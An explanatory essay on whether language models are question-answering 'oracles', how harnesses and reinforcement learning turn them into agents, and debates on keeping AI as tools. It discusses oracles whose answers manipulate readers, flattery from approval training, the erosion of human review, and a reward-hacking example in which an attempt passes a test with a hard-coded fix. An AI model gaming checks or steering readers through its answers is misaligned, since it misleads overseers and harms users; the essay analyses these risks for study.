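# Are large language models oracles that cannot learn or act, and could scaling them yield AGI?

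## What does it mean to call a language model an oracle?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text in reply to a user's request. Some people call these models oracles, meaning that they answer when someone asks but do not act on the world or learn from what happens to them. Some also believe that making the models bigger will not change this, and so will never yield artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system able to do or learn the range of cognitive tasks that a human can. The word "oracle" is older than these models and originally meant something narrower.

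### What a language model computes

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to each word that could come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for", for which an illustrative model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write an essay or a computer program, the software picks a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating the process for each word. If it picks "all" in this example, the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77, so the chance of getting "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

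Strictly, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are one token each, while the German "Energieinhalt" (energy content) takes three. The model computes p(w | c; θ), the probability of the next token, w, given the text so far, c, and the model's weights, θ. The weights are adjustable numbers inside the neural network, a large web of simple units that each multiply their inputs by some weights and pass on a result. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights.

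Pretraining, the first stage of training, sets the weights. Jurafsky and Martin compare it to a guessing game that the mathematician Claude Shannon devised around 1950, in which a player guesses a hidden passage piece by piece and hears the right answer after each mistake. The model does this over a large body of text, more than 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B. At each position it receives a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the passage above continues with "all", the penalty is −ln 0.44, about 0.8. If it continues with "that", the penalty is −ln 0.08, about 2.5. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. The network picks up facts from this process rather than from anyone typing them in, because it cannot do well at completing "The square root of 4 is" or "The author of *A Room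 of One's Own* is" without encoding some arithmetic and some literary history.

Later stages of training adjust the same weights to make the model follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. After training ends, the weights normally stay fixed while the public uses the model.

The context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time, does change from one use to the next. When someone asks a chatbot a question, the software assembles a single text from the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the new question, in that order. The model then extends that text one token at a time until it produces a token that marks the end of the answer. The model itself is a "memory-less" function, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts it, and nothing inside it carries over from one call to the next. A chatbot seems to follow a conversation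 because the software puts the earlier messages back into the window each time. The window has grown from about 4,000 tokens in early GPT models to 200,000 and more, according to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026).

The practical effect is easiest to see by comparison with a person. A new employee leaves the client's order number off an invoice on Monday, and the manager points this out. When the same client needs another invoice on Friday, the employee includes the number.

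Suppose the manager gives the job to a plain language model instead. On Monday the correction enters the context window, where it affects the probability of every token in the second draft, and that draft includes the order number. When a conversation ends, Jurafsky and Martin write, "whatever was learned has vanished". On Friday the manager opens a new conversation and types Monday's original request. The weights and the context are the same as they were for Monday's first draft, so p(w | c; θ) is the same too, and the model is just as likely to leave the number off. The wording of the invoice may differ because tokens are drawn at random, but the correction has no effect on it.

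### Where the word "oracle" comes from

The term entered discussions of AI about a decade before ChatGPT, and it first referred to a very different machine. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) worried that a future system far more intelligent than any human might use its power to pursue flawed goals. One proposed remedy was to restrict what such a system could do. They defined an Oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions", and examined ways of keeping it to that role. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

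Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whom LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry, credits with the name, later placed the oracle among several types of advanced AI in the book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace's reading-group summary, *Superintelligence 15*, sets them out:

- An oracle does nothing but answer questions.
- A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one.
- A sovereign acts on its own in the world, possibly in pursuit of long-range objectives.
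- A tool is software that its makers did not design to pursue goals at all.

The types overlap. An oracle could be just a tool, or it could have goals of its own that it can pursue only through its answers. Bostrom also thought that each type could more or less emulate the others, which raises the question of how different a system that answers questions is from one that acts.

A pocket calculator, to use Bostrom's example, is already an oracle on this definition, and a superhuman one within arithmetic. The definition restricts how a system can affect the world, but it sets no limit on the system's intelligence and doesn't mention learning. A machine that learned from every question would still be an oracle in the 2012 sense, provided that it only gave answers. When people today call language models oracles and mean partly that the models cannot learn, they are adding a condition that the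 2012 definition doesn't include.

### Why the early chat models seemed to fit

A model fresh from pretraining is not quite an oracle, even in the narrow sense, because it does not reliably answer questions. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example from early work with OpenAI's GPT models. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model wrote "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." That is a reasonable continuation if the text is a list of exercises, but it doesn't answer the request. LessWrong's entry uses a separate term, "predictor", for this sort of system, which takes in data and produces probabilities over what might come next. Training on instructions and responses shifted the models from predicting text in general to answering users' questions.

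ChatGPT closely resembled an oracle when it appeared in late 2022. It produced nothing until a user wrote to it, and it kept nothing between conversations. In its basic form it had no tools for searching the web, opening files or sending messages, so it could affect the world only through people who read its answers. In July 2023 a writer for the magazine Skeptic asked one version of ChatGPT for the date and got 8 November 2021. A newer version gave the correct date but could not say what had happened the day before, most likely because the software around it put the date, but no news, into the context window. One participant in a forum discussion, *LLM's have turned out more human like, more oracle like*, applied Bostrom's term to the models because they answered questions and did not act, and described them as "not very agent-like by default".

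In 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom imagined engineers working hard to restrict a powerful system to answering questions. Nobody had to restrict the early chat models this way, because their developers had not yet connected them to anything they could act on. A developer can change that by connecting the model to other software, so the fact that the word "oracle" fit the systems of 2022 is only weak evidence about later ones.

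### Separating the claims

People who call a language model an oracle today usually mean that it cannot act, meaning it affects the world only by answering, and that it cannot learn, meaning nothing that happens to it improves it lastingly. They often also predict that scaling will not change either limitation.

*AGI Is Not Coming*, a post on Federico Torrielli's blog, makes two arguments that are easy to mistake for one. The first is that frozen parameters leave a model unable to learn "in any meaningful sense", so it can only perform. The second moves from that claim to the conclusion that, if AGI means a system that learns and adapts on its own across many domains, models of this kind are a dead end, and neither scaling nor clever software around the model will help. The second argument needs its own support, even if the first is correct.

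The claims that a language model cannot learn and that it cannot act are independent. A clerk who had full access to the company's accounts and email but forgot each day's events overnight could act but not learn. On Friday the clerk would write, send and file an invoice, but leave out the order number again. An adviser who sat in a closed room, answering written questions and remembering every one, would give better answers about invoices on Friday than on Monday but would have no way to send an invoice. Someone who has seen a language model book flights or repair software therefore still knows little about whether it will do the job better next month. Evidence that a model improves is likewise weak evidence that it can be left to work alone.

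The prediction about scale is a different kind of claim because it concerns causes and the future. Scaling a model means increasing what Jurafsky and Martin name as the main determinants of its performance: the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computing power used in training. Even if no model in use today could learn, a larger one might or might not be able to. If today's models can act well, they might owe that to the tools developers attached to them and hardly at all to their size. A critic who said the models cannot act would then be wrong, but could still be right about scaling.

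The answer also depends on what "the model" refers to. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) distinguishes the trained model from the deployed system, the product that developers build around it with instructions, tools and storage. Confusing the two does the most damage when people discuss memory. Some users believe that a chatbot steadily learns from their chats, and others believe that it is "stateless" and remembers nothing. Lin rejects both beliefs. The weights are stateless in that they do not change during ordinary use, but a product can store information elsewhere.

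### Where Monday's correction could be stored

Lin names three such places: the context window, records outside the model, and the weights. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey that compares memory in brains and machines, divides the subject the same way. The manager's correction could be stored in any of the three, and what happens on Friday depends on which one.

The simplest course is to keep Monday's conversation open. When the manager types the new request on Friday, the correction is still in the context window, and the invoice comes out right. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model does better using the text in its context window while its weights stay fixed. This works only while the conversation continues and all the text fits in the window. A bigger window allows a longer conversation, but the computation needed to run the model rises steeply with the length of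 the text. The correction is also still lost if the manager closes the conversation and starts another.

Alternatively, the manager or the software could save the correction to a file: "This client needs an order number on every invoice." On Friday the software finds the line and places it in the new context window before the model begins. Systems that write computer code already depend on this. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how they save drafts and the state of their work outside the prompt so that they can resume when the window resets. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) observes that without stored experience, a system starts every episode as if it were the first and repeats its mistakes. A note helps only if it is accurate, the software retrieves it when it is needed, and the model applies it.

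The remaining option is to change the weights by training the model further on Monday's exchange. The model would then get Friday's invoice right with an empty context window and no file to consult. This is closest to what most people imagine happened in the employee's head, but models are not updated this way in ordinary use. A company may keep its chat logs and train a later model on them, so the correction could in principle reach a successor's weights months later, but the model the manager spoke to on Monday is unchanged. Changing the weights also raises a problem that teaching an employee does not, because one set of weights usually serves every customer, and a change made for one client's invoices could alter everyone else's answers.

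Whether a model "cannot learn" depends a lot on which of these places you count. An employee who forgot the correction overnight but read it on a sticky note on Friday would still produce a good invoice. Some managers would say the employee had learned, and others would want to see what the employee did without the note.

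## What separates answering questions from acting?

An agent chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again in pursuit of a goal. By that definition, a clerk with access to a company's email is an agent, and an adviser who answers written questions in a closed room is an oracle. The distinction is less clear if a junior colleague carries out whatever the adviser writes and reports back what happened. Together the two can do everything the clerk can do, although the adviser still only answers questions.

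### Predicting and choosing

Theorists distinguish answering from acting with two mathematical ideals, the predictor and the policy. Both take in a history, but a predictor gives probabilities for what comes next, while a policy gives an action. An agent's policy picks that action for its expected consequences. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter builds such a policy out of a predictor in *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments*.

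The predictor comes from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 worked out how to predict the next symbol in a sequence without knowing what produces the sequence. His method considers every process that a computer program could describe, and gives each a starting weight of about 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. A process that needs ten more bits than another starts with about 1/1,024 of the other's weight. As symbols arrive, processes that predicted them badly lose weight. The forecast for the next symbol is the weighted average of all the processes' predictions. After 01010101, "repeat 01" has a large weight because its program is short. "Repeat 01 four times, then print only zeros" fits the same data but needs a longer program, so it has less weight.

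Hutter shows that these forecasts converge on the true probabilities if a computable process generates the sequence. No real computer can carry out the full method. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes it as an incomputable solution to all "passive" prediction problems, meaning those in which the forecast doesn't affect what happens.

Hutter next lets the system make a choice that doesn't affect the outcome it predicts. Suppose that carrying an umbrella causes 0.1 units of inconvenience in any weather, and that getting wet causes 0.5. Leaving the umbrella at home then has an expected inconvenience of 0.5 times the chance of rain, so it is worth carrying whenever that chance is above 20%. The decision requires only a forecast and simple arithmetic, not planning, because umbrellas don't affect the weather.

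For a full agent, the probability of the next observation depends on its earlier actions as well as its earlier observations, so a good choice today may bring no benefit until later. Say a company has two days to collect an unpaid invoice. A demand letter has a 50% chance of bringing in the money today, but if it fails, it annoys the customer and leaves only a 10% chance tomorrow, so the total chance is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55%. A phone call to ask what is wrong with the invoice brings in nothing today but raises tomorrow's chance to 90%. A system that plans only for today sends the letter, while one that plans for both days makes the call.

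AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, plans in this way over all its remaining steps. At each step it considers every available action, averages over the observations that might follow, and assumes that it will also choose well later. It gets its probabilities from Solomonoff's weighted average, extended so that the observations each candidate process produces depend on the agent's actions. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but concedes that it too is uncomputable.

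Comparing Solomonoff's predictor with AIXI shows that an agent differs from an oracle in pursuing a goal, not in being more intelligent. Solomonoff's predictor forecasts about as well as anything could, but it has no goal. AIXI adds a measure of loss and a search for actions that reduce it. A language model fresh from pretraining belongs with the predictors, because the software draws each token according to its probability alone, regardless of what the token may lead to.

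### Putting an oracle in a loop

A few lines of ordinary software can supply what a predictor lacks. Take an oracle that answers any question well, and a program that does the following:

1. It sends the oracle a goal, a record of everything that has happened so far, and the question "Which action now is most likely to get this invoice paid?"
2. It receives an answer, such as "Ask the customer what is wrong with the invoice."
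3. It carries out the answer and adds the result to the record: the order number is missing.
4. It returns to the first step.

On the second round the oracle answers "Send a corrected invoice with the order number", and the program sends one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a way someone could turn a question-answering system into an agent, on purpose or by accident. The paper also points out that the goal can be part of the text. If a language model with no training beyond pretraining is given a goal and a situation, it will continue with what a person with that goal would probably have written.

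The loop adds initiative, because the program sends the next question without waiting for a user. It adds persistence, because the program includes the goal and the record with each question, even though the oracle itself keeps nothing. It also adds feedback, because the second answer depends on what happened after the first. The oracle doesn't change, so it can be true that a model only answers questions even when the product built on it takes actions such as sending invoices.

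Oracles and agents do differ. The invoice loop steers events because its question is about how to steer them. The same oracle could answer "How likely is this customer to pay by Friday if nobody does anything?", and that answer would serve no goal of the oracle's. A more worrying system would choose its answers for their effect on the reader, whatever the question. A commenter in the forum thread *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* imagines a medical program that "cures" a disease by writing a report so frightening that the patient dies. Another participant replies that this program is still an agent, because a tool would keep the choice of an answer separate from the choice of how to present it. Switching off the loop makes the invoice system harmless, but it would not stop the medical program, which can do harm as long as someone reads its report.

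Even an honest answer can lead a system's owner to make it an agent. *Tools want to become agents*, another forum post, describes a question-answering system that must find the best plan for reaching a goal with its owner's resources. The system is one of those resources, so the best plan may well be to let it act.

### A person who checks each answer

The obvious safeguard is to have a person decide whether to carry out each answer. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for systems of this kind in the early 2010s and called them tools. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, quotes the argument at length. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow that route, change the settings or ignore it. In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent may calculate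 which action would score best in the same way, but the tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while the agent executes the action.

With a person in this position, the combination pursues that person's purposes as well as the goal in the program. The manager who reads "Send a final demand" may know that the customer has just been in hospital, and refuse. The manager also has other goals that were not in the question, such as keeping the customer.

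That only holds while people really do the checking. Gwern gives several reasons why checking tends to weaken. People check less as they come to trust a system. A summary can leave out the drawback its reader would have cared about most, a point Gwern credits to Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2012 oracle paper. The person may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where humans and computers play as partners, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, the humans' mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

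Checking also takes time. If software drafts an action in ten seconds and a manager needs two minutes to review it, dropping the review makes the process thirteen times as fast. As the software gets faster, the review accounts for a larger share of the delay. The manager keeps the combination from being an ordinary agent by understanding the proposals and rejecting some of them, but approving everything unread only adds delay.

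### Four questions to ask of a system

Agency comes in degrees, so asking whether something is an agent often leads to an argument about what the word means. Four narrower questions are more useful.

- **Does it act without a fresh question each time?** This is initiative. A system that carries out fifty steps after one request has more of it than a system that waits for a prompt before every step.
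- **Does it select actions by their consequences?** The test is whether it would choose differently if the same action led somewhere else.
- **Does it keep a goal through obstacles?** When the first method fails, a system with this property tries another and doesn't stop or drift to a different task.
- **Does it set its own goals?** Only final goals count here. A system that decides to phone a customer in order to collect a debt has chosen a step towards a goal that someone else gave it.

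| System | Acts without a fresh question | Selects by consequences | Keeps a goal through obstacles | Sets its own goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | With one fixed response | No |
| Route planner | No | Ranks routes, but the driver acts | No | No |
| Chess program | During a game | Yes | During a game | No |
| Oracle in the invoice loop | Yes | Yes | While the loop runs | No |
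| Employee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often |

A system can have one of these properties and lack the others. A thermostat runs all winter without a request, although it never compares the consequences of what it does. A route planner makes that kind of comparison but doesn't act on the result.

### What philosophers require

Accounts of agency differ mainly in how many of these properties they require. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" requires few. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) summarises it as the view that a system is an agent if it is useful to understand its behaviour as an attempt to achieve some objective. The invoice loop easily qualifies, as does a chess program, since the best way to predict the program's next move is to assume that it is trying to win.

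Kenton and colleagues want a test that depends less on what an observer finds useful. They define an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right with probability 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change goes left. A rock that is the perfect size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

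This turns the second question on the list into an experiment. If someone converts a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves as before and fails to control the temperature. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, which is training that uses rewards to make successful attempts more likely. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because a frozen policy cannot adapt.

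That verdict only partly applies to a language model. Its weights are frozen too, but its context window can include a description of what has changed. If the model reads that the "send" button now deletes messages, it may well choose a different action with the same weights. A model that reliably adapts in this way passes the test through in-context learning, at least for changes that someone can describe in text.

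The philosopher Patrick Butlin takes a more favorable view of reinforcement learning, arguing that artificial systems trained this way meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. He also argues that those which use a model of their environment to search ahead can act for reasons. On this view, agency depends on learning from interaction to pursue a goal, even if engineers chose the reward.

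*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) requires far more of an agent and concludes that language models are not autonomous agents. Its example of an agent is a bacterium swimming towards sugar, which meets three conditions. The bacterium produces its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings (individuality). Some things are good for it and others bad because it must keep itself going (normativity). It also starts its own movement towards the sugar (interactional asymmetry). A language model fails the first condition because people and hardware, rather than its own activity, keep it in existence. It fails the second because its developers choose the error measure used to train it. It partly meets the third. A model on its own only reacts to prompts, but the paper accepts that software which feeds a model's output back to it gives the model more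 of the initiative.

Of the four questions, they insist on the last, and they also require self-maintenance, which isn't on the list. They acknowledge that a rival school, which treats minds as information processing, can easily call language models agents. Their verdict therefore has little bearing on what such a system can get done. The invoice loop would fail their test and still collect the money, and the fact that it isn't alive is no reason to worry less about what it might do to customers.

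### How answers alone can change the world

A system that scores zero on all four questions can still have large effects, because people act on what it tells them. Gwern points to navigation apps. Each driver gets the route that looks quickest, but when thousands follow the same advice, they change the traffic it was based on. This can slow everyone down, and residents of Los Angeles and other places have complained about it.

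A forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose a bank's customers will leave their money in place if they expect others to do the same, and an oracle publishes a forecast of how many will withdraw their savings this week. If it forecasts 3%, people stay calm and 3% withdraw. If it forecasts 80%, people panic and 80% withdraw. Either forecast would be accurate once published. If f(p) is the share who withdraw after reading the forecast p, then any p for which f(p) = p is correct, and accuracy alone doesn't settle which one the oracle should give. An oracle designed only to be accurate could therefore publish either forecast, and its choice would determine whether there was a bank run. Bengio and his co-authors raised this problem in 2025.

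They suggest asking about a world in which the answer has no influence, for instance because someone deletes it before anyone reads it. For the bank, that question has a single right answer. But the answer describes a world without the forecast, so it may turn out wrong if the bank publishes it. The hypothetical must also be consistent with what the system has learned. A conditional probability is a ratio, and if the condition is impossible, the ratio is zero divided by zero, so any answer would be as good as any other.

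Influence on the reader is subtler when a system learns from people's reactions. Researchers had proposed making a recommender system safer by rewarding it for the clicks that a model of the user predicts instead of real clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues found a gap in the proposal. A user model built from past clicks already reflects how people change when they see certain content. If people responded to that content differently, the system would recommend different things, and by Kenton and colleagues' test, that means the system is influencing people in a goal-directed way.

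Chat models raise a similar concern. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, note that training on human approval rewards answers for their effect on the people who judge them. Flattery is a familiar result of this training, which may leave even a chatbot with no tools further from a pure predictor than it looks.

### Whether to keep AI systems as tools

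Bengio and colleagues think developers should build powerful systems that remain oracles. In the 2025 paper they name three pillars of agency: goals, intelligence, and affordances, the range of actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent and have goals, but has almost no affordances. They argue that a dangerous agent needs all three, so removing one would prevent most ways of losing control. Their proposed "Scientist AI" is intelligent but has no goals, and can only give probabilities.

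The system Bengio and colleagues propose would have one part that generates possible explanations of the data and another that uses them to estimate how likely an answer is, given a question. It would treat a sentence in its training data as evidence that someone wrote it, not as evidence that it is true or as an example to imitate. It would keep no memory between questions. Bengio and colleagues expect such a system to help with science by ranking experiments by how much each would reduce uncertainty, with people carrying them out. It could also check other AI systems by estimating the chance that a proposed action will cause harm and blocking the action if that chance is too high.

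The 2026 paper adds a mathematical argument, whose central requirement is that training never reward a predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. According to the argument, a predictor could cause serious harm only if it underestimated danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Very few possible predictors do this, and nothing in the training favours them, so under the paper's assumptions training is very unlikely to produce one. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for turning ordinary text into suitable training data, but not a working method. The argument also doesn't cover today's chat models, which developers do train on people's reactions, or cases where people put an honest predictor in a loop.

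Gwern objects that tools will lose to agents, first because tools are less useful. People want to reach their destination, not just get good advice about the route. Anyone who removes the human step gains speed and saves wages, so competitors feel pressure to do the same. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on AI risk, likewise says that laboratories are making their systems more agentic because users want this.

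Gwern's second objection is that agents also learn better, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a seller wants to find the highest price, to the nearest dollar, that a customer will accept between $0 and $1,000. Watching sales at random prices might take around a thousand observations. A seller who can pick each price tries $500, then $250 or $750 depending on the reply, and finishes in about ten tries. Gwern's larger example is Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, which first reached a professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games. It became superhuman only after it played against itself and explored positions that no human game contained.

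The argument about learning is a weaker case against oracles than it first appears. Gwern counts many things as actions, including a network's choice of which part of an image to process. AlphaGo's self-play took place entirely inside a computer. An oracle in the 2012 sense could learn by both methods, since that definition puts no limit on learning. Bengio and colleagues' proposal for choosing experiments would also recover part of the advantage, but only as fast as people could run the experiments. An oracle still can't learn quickly about things that no simulator captures, such as how real customers respond to a phone call.

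The argument about usefulness is harder to answer. A company that wants its invoices paid has good reason to buy a system that can pay them instead of an oracle, however safe the oracle is. LawZero, the non-profit organisation where Bengio leads the scientific work on Scientist AI, seems to be under the same pressure. The announcement of its safety argument, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes agentic extensions of the predictor as the direction of its current research.

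## How does a text predictor become an agent?

Developers turn a language model into an agent by connecting it to software, called a harness, that carries out actions the model writes as text. They also train the model further so that it writes better actions. The program that got an invoice paid by questioning an oracle was a simple harness, but it relied on an oracle that answered any question well. Real language models were much less reliable, and the first agents built from them worked poorly.

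### One task from start to finish

Suppose a function in a company's invoicing program should add 20% tax to a price, but it has a bug. An automatic test checks that the function turns 100 into 120. The test fails, so a programmer opens a coding agent and types "Fix the failing test."

1. The harness assembles the context as it would for a chat, but adds descriptions of the tools on offer. These might read a file, edit a file or run a command.
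2. The model continues this text with a tool call, a short text in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs. This one asks to run the tests.
3. The harness recognises the format, runs the tests and adds the output to the context. The function returned 100.2 instead of 120.
4. The model runs again on the longer text and writes a call to read the file. The harness adds the contents, which include the line "return price + rate".
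5. The model writes a call that changes the line to "return price * (1 + rate)", and the harness edits the file.
6. The model calls for the tests again, and the harness adds the result. They pass.
7. The model writes a sentence describing the fix, with no tool call in it. The harness therefore stops and shows the sentence to the programmer.

The model produced only text. The wrong total of 100.2 influenced what it did next only because the harness put that number in the context window. The context at step t is c_t = (o₁, a₁, …, o_t), the observations and actions so far, in order. The model supplies a policy π(a_t | c_t), the probability of each possible next action. An action is a string of tokens, so its probability is the product of the next-token probabilities that the model already computes.

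*Agentic Large Language Models* summarizes the design as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". The harness runs tools, usually limits the number of steps, and may require a person to approve certain actions.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the loop in roughly this form. OpenAI's WebGPT had already browsed the web in 2021, but ReAct added "thoughts", pieces of written reasoning between the actions. A thought changes nothing outside the model, but it stays in the context, where it can hold a plan or a note that the last search failed. The researchers used Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model without changing its weights and put one to six worked examples in the prompt. In a text game about household chores, ReAct beat systems trained on thousands of examples by 34 percentage points.

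ReAct's results were less impressive on questions that required several facts from Wikipedia. It answered 27.4% correctly, compared with 29.4% when the same model reasoned without looking anything up. Looking things up nearly eliminated invented facts, which accounted for 56% of the failures the researchers examined when the model didn't look things up and none when it did. But the model often got stuck repeating the same thought and action.

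### Why the early agents were weak

In 2023 researchers began testing such loops on more realistic work. *WebArena* (2023) gave models 812 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a software-development site. The best agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, completed 14.41% of them, while people completed 78.24%. When the instructions told it to stop if a task was impossible, GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the possible tasks. The older GPT-3.5 tended to repeat invalid actions or run out of steps. *AgentBench* (2023), which tested models in several other environments, concluded that even GPT-4 was not ready for practical use as an agent.

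The models were also bad at the work itself. *SWE-bench* (2023) tested them on 2,294 problems from real software projects, and the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96%. A harness can't compensate for a model that writes the wrong fix and doesn't detect the error.

The models' weaknesses mattered more on long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of finishing a 20-step task and about an 8% chance of finishing a 50-step task. Pretraining probably did little to teach the models to recover, because the web contains far more finished code than records of someone pressing the wrong button, noticing, and going back.

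Worked examples in the prompt didn't fill this gap. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced ReAct's success in the household game mainly to examples that closely resembled the task. Even swapping in synonyms could hurt performance.

Researchers disagree about how to fix these failures. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) attributes them to architecture, argues that neither better prompts nor scaling would remove them, and calls for agents that work inside a persistent workspace. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, attributes much of the recent progress to training and considers a harness necessary but not sufficient.

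ReAct had already produced some evidence for the second view. With prompting alone, ReAct was the worst of the four methods tested on smaller PaLM models. It became the best once those models were trained to copy 3,000 successful runs. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way did better than a 62-billion-parameter model prompted with any of the four methods.

### Training on outcomes

Training a model to copy successful runs still requires someone or something to produce those runs. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards doesn't need such examples, as long as a program can check the result. The model attempts a task many times, the program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

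Let x be the task, y a complete attempt and R(y) its reward, say 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The model with weights θ produces y with probability π_θ(y | x), so its average reward is

J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y | x) R(y), summed over all possible attempts.

Training needs the gradient ∇J, the direction in which small changes to the weights raise J fastest. Because ∇π = π ∇log π, the gradient is itself an average over the model's own attempts:

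∇J = average of (R(y) − b) ∇log π_θ(y | x).

This is the policy-gradient rule. We sample some attempts, then adjust the weights to make each one more probable if its reward was above a baseline b, and less probable if it was below. The baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average. The rule doesn't require an example answer to copy or any knowledge of how the checker works.

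Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular version of the method, takes the baseline from the attempts themselves. It gives attempt i an advantage of A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation, where r_i is its reward and the mean and standard deviation come from its group. Here are four attempts at the invoice bug:

| Attempt | What happened | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Multiplied the price by 1 + rate, and the test passed | 1 | 1 |
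| 2 | Edited the wrong function | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | Ran out of steps | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Changed the line to "return price + 20", and the test passed | 1 | 1 |

The mean reward is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are 1, −1, −1 and 1. Training raises the probability of everything the model wrote in attempts 1 and 4, including any wasted steps, and lowers it for attempts 2 and 3. Over many groups, wasted steps appear in both failures and successes, so their effects tend to cancel, while useful steps become more probable.

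Attempt 4 is wrong for every price except 100, but it earns the full reward because the test used only that price. This kind of training is limited by how well its checker detects wrong answers.

It also teaches nothing when all the attempts in a group get the same reward. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the standard deviation of the rewards for k successes in G attempts is √(k(G − k))/G, and that this number sets the strength of the update. It is largest when half the attempts succeed and zero when all succeed or all fail. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in a group about 66% of the time. On a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, they estimated that 44% of groups of eight would have identical rewards.

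In the best-known demonstration, *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025) took a model that had only been pretrained and rewarded it for correct final answers in mathematics, for code that passed tests, and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. DeepSeek-AI did not restrict the content of the reasoning. The model's average score on the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches. It also sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a line of reasoning, which made its work hard to read but did not reduce its reward. The same method can train agents. Each attempt is then a whole run of tool calls and results, usually with one reward at the end.

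Pretraining rewards the model for matching text that people wrote. A working repair that no programmer has thought of gets no reward if the next token in the data is different. Reinforcement learning rewards the result, so that repair scores as well as a familiar one, and so does a trick like attempt 4. After this training, the software still draws tokens according to their probabilities, but tokens that led to success are now more probable. The predictor has become a policy in the full sense, at least on tasks like those it trained on.

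### New abilities or old ones?

The model generates every attempt that reinforcement learning rewards. Some researchers therefore argue that this training only brings out what the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) could already do.

Researchers often test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a pass@1 of 5% but a pass@64 of about 96%. If training raises its pass@1 to 50%, the model becomes far more useful, but it could already solve the problem given enough attempts.

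Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt but fell with 256. The researchers read the base models' successful solutions to the hardest problems and found valid reasoning in most of them, so the models weren't just guessing. Training a model on a stronger model's written solutions, by contrast, did extend what it could solve.

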